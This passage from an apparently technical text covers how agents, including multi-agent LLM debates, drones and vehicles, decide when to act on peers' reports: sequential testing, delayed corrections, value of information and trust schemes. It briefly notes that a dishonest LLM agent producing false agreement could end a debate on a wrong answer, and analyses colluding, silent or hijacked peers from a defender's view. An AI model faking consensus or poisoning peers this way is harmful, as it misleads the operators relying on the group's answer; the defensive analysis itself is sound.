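Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied Wald's test to debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After every round, a judge, also Claude Opus 4.6, scored from 0 to 1 how closely the three positions agreed. Under the test, the debate stopped once that level of agreement was strong enough evidence of a correct answer. Morandi used 40 separate questions from each set to estimate how the scores differed between right and wrong answers, and limited each debate to eight rounds.

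| Questions | Method | Correct | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Wald's test | 94.2% | 32 | 116.1 |

On the school mathematics, the test needed 3.7 times fewer calls than five rounds of debate. On the multiple-choice questions it needed 2.1 times as many, because 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit. The judge's average score on those questions was 0.95 for wrong answers and 0.93 for right ones. The models agreed almost completely whether they were right or wrong, so their agreement couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, and nothing pushed the running total towards either limit.

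The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. A single vote without debate was as accurate as the other two methods and used less computation, so the test mostly avoided unnecessary debate. Its calibration step was more useful, because it can show before deployment that agreement is poor evidence of a correct answer on a particular kind of question.

Morandi also simulated scores that depended on the previous round's score, as they would in a real debate. With a strong correlation of 0.6, error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% the test was supposed to guarantee. Morandi did not test dishonest agents, but notes that an agent producing false agreement could make a debate stop quickly on a wrong answer.

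### Corrections that arrive too late

Waiting also means that agents act on older information, which can cause a different kind of error when they keep adjusting a quantity. Suppose the drones are deciding how many of them should search the school. By the time they confirm a report that it needs more searchers, the report is two minutes old and several drones have already gone there. The others respond to it and go too. Later reports that the school has too many searchers are also out of date once confirmed, so too many drones leave.

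Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses a mathematical model of this problem. Each agent holds an estimate, moves towards its neighbours' estimates and receives corrections towards the truth that are based on an earlier error. In the simplest case, with one agent, the error e changes according to

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - c\,e_{t-\delta}$$

Here c is the strength of the correction and δ is the number of rounds by which it is late. The error dies away only if

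$$0 < c < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}\right)$$

The limit on c is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two and 0.285 with five. If the delay is two rounds, the error starts at 1 and c is 0.8, the corrections keep pushing the estimate down after it has passed the truth, and the error reaches −1.56 in the fourth round. The corrections then push the estimate too far up, the error reaches 2.15 in the eighth round, and the swings keep growing. With c at 0.4, the error would have shrunk to zero.

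We don't yet know whether groups of language models behave like this without outside control. The first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (June 2026) reported that experiments on five models had confirmed the predicted oscillations, and that the effect disappeared when agents answered factual questions with evidence. Itkin's September revision withdraws much of this. In the experiments with numerical estimates, a separate program calculated the late corrections, and the prompt included an instruction to follow them. When the corrections were five rounds late, estimates swung past the truth in 96% to 100% of runs for five of six models, and in 58% for the sixth. With up-to-date corrections, this happened in at most 4% of runs. The agents evidently passed on the program's oscillations, but that doesn't establish that an ordinary verifier would cause any.

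Itkin then ran a larger study in which agents answered 400 factual questions with a verifier that responded either immediately or five rounds late. Itkin could not determine whether the delay made errors fluctuate more or less, largely because the agents often declined to answer. The share of correct answers was about the same in both conditions.

A leak is either there or not, so a late correction cannot make a drone overshoot the truth in the same way. The result matters more for quantities such as the number of searchers. A higher corroboration threshold adds to the delay there, so agents that wait longer for confirmation should change their plans in smaller steps.

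### Whether one more report is worth the wait

Wald's test limits the number of answers an agent needs, but it takes no account of what happens while the agent waits. To include this, the agent can compare the benefit of one more answer with the loss that the delay would cause. If it has to decide now, it picks the option with the smaller expected loss:

$$R(p) = \min\{\,p\,L_{\text{missed}},\ (1-p)\,L_{\text{false}}\,\}$$

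Here p is the current probability of a hazard, and the two losses are those of a missed and a false action, as in the earlier action threshold. Another answer will change p to p₊ if it is a report and to p₋ if it is a denial. The value of that answer is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss on average:

$$V = R(p) - \left[P(\text{report})\,R(p_+) + P(\text{denial})\,R(p_-)\right]$$

If delay costs c per second and the answer should take t seconds, waiting is worthwhile when V is greater than ct.

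Suppose ignoring a real leak and acting on a false warning each carry a loss of 1, and two reports have raised the probability of a leak to 29%. If the drone decides now, it should ignore the warning, with an expected loss of 0.29. A third report confirming the leak would raise the probability to 72% and change the drone's decision, while a denial would lower it to 14%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the expected loss after asking is 0.18, a reduction of 0.11. If the answer takes 10 seconds, the drone should wait as long as each second of delay adds less than about 1% of the loss from a mistake.

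This calculation can end the drone's wait too early because it includes only the next answer. After one report, the probability is 6%. One more report would raise it to 29%, still too low to change the decision, so the value of one more answer is zero. Two more answers together have a value of 0.014, because two more reports would raise the probability above 50%. An agent should therefore consider the value of several answers together, especially when it can request them in parallel.

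Silence from compromised peers does much more damage when there is a firm deadline. Suppose drone 8 will reach the school in 20 seconds and needs three answers by then. If all five peers in the first example are honest and respond, the drone gets three answers in time in 98% of cases. If two of them are compromised and stay silent, that falls to 65%. The average wait with two silent peers is 18.3 seconds, which is within the deadline, so an operator who looked only at averages would not see the problem.

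### Hazard warnings between vehicles

Engineers have worked on this problem in networks where vehicles warn each other about crashes, ice and blocked roads. A car must decide before it reaches the hazard, and it may have had no earlier contact with the vehicles that sent the warnings. In *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad Hoc Networks*, Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues (2008) proposed judging the reported event instead of relying only on each sender's reputation. The car weights each report by the type of sender, the type of event, and how close the sender was to the event in place and time, then combines the weighted reports.

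One study compared three ways of combining cars' reports of a crash: majority voting, Bayesian updating and Dempster–Shafer theory. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a report support a claim without treating the remaining doubt as evidence against it. If a car gives a report a weight of 0.4, the study's Bayesian method assumes the report is right 40% of the time, so it lowers the odds of a crash. Dempster–Shafer theory assigns 0.4 to "there is a crash" and 0.6 to "don't know". With three such reports, Dempster–Shafer theory gives a belief of 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, while the Bayesian method, starting from even odds, gives 23%. At a weight of 0.8, both methods give about 99%.

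In their simulations, Dempster–Shafer theory did better than the other two. Part of the difference comes from how they set up the Bayesian method. A Bayesian model could give a report from a sender the car knows little about a likelihood ratio close to 1, instead of treating the sender as a habitual liar. Dempster–Shafer theory is also vulnerable to collusion when the car treats the reports as independent. Five colluding vehicles with a weight of only 0.4 each would produce a belief of 92%. Both approaches are still among the most popular for vehicle networks, according to *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026).

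Most later systems still make the car choose yes or no, even when it has little evidence. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) reviewed nine of them and found none that postpones a decision for lack of evidence. One of the nine explicitly rejected waiting for confirmations as too slow.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut's own system, CREST, lets the car delay its decision until the evidence for one answer exceeds the evidence for the other by a set margin. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and collecting reports. CREST weights each report by its age and by the sender's trust score and distance from the event, and it treats conflict between reports as uncertainty. If the car is still unsure when it reaches the event, it follows a policy chosen in advance, such as taking the more likely answer.

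In simulations with fourteen kinds of attack, CREST had a decision error of 0.051, compared with 0.162 and 0.106 for two earlier systems. When it used the best guess as its final policy, it missed fewer hazards and made fewer unnecessary detours than the same kind of rule without the option to wait. Waiting can reduce both errors because a car has usually heard from several vehicles by the time it is closer to the crash, whereas it may have heard from only one if it is forced to decide early.

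CREST also limits each attacker's influence, because a single report can change the margin by no more than its weight. To reverse a correct decision, attackers must move the margin from one threshold past zero to the other, so their combined weight must be at least twice the threshold. This protects against a few untrusted vehicles but not against a large group that has earned high trust scores.

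The final policy also affects which attack is easiest. If unsure cars take the detour, an attacker can divert traffic by creating doubt, without convincing anyone that there has been a crash. Casting doubt on a real warning is enough to keep cars heading towards a crash if the policy is to carry on when unsure. An operator should compare the harm from these two attacks and from honest mistakes when choosing the policy.

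### Provisional action and direct checks

A car can respond to an unconfirmed warning by slowing down, rather than ignoring it or taking a detour. Suppose the car is travelling at 90 kilometres an hour when it receives a warning of a crash 2 kilometres ahead, and the last exit is 500 metres before the crash. It has 60 seconds to decide whether to leave the road, or 90 seconds if it slows to 60 kilometres an hour. Slowing down makes the car safer if the warning is true, does little harm if it is false, and gives other vehicles more time to confirm it.

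Actions that do little harm if mistaken and are easy to reverse need much less evidence than more harmful ones. If postponing a visit to the school sets drone 8 back a fiftieth as much as flying into gas would, the earlier formula puts the threshold for postponing at about 2%. One report is enough, because it raises the probability to 6%. The drone can search other buildings first and drop the school from its list only if more reports arrive. Khan and colleagues' robotic arm slowed down after a single report of defects, which makes sense as a provisional action of this kind.

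Provisional actions again let one-shot poisoning have a limited effect, so they should expire. If nobody confirms the leak within five minutes, the drone returns the school to its place on the list. The operator should also limit how many unconfirmed warnings from one sender can be in force at once. Otherwise a hijacked drone could keep the school unsearched by sending a new warning whenever the last one expired, or postpone the search of every building in town.

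The drone can use the extra time to check for itself. Suppose again that the probability is 29% and that its sensor detects 70% of real leaks and never gives a false alarm. Checking the school would then reduce the expected loss by 0.20, compared with 0.11 for another peer's answer. If each second of delay adds 0.005 to the expected loss, asking a peer, which takes 10 seconds, has a net benefit of 0.06. A check that takes 20 seconds is better, with a net benefit of 0.10. If the check takes a minute, the delay adds more to the expected loss than the check removes, so the drone should ask a peer instead, unless it suspects that one attacker controls the peers it can reach.
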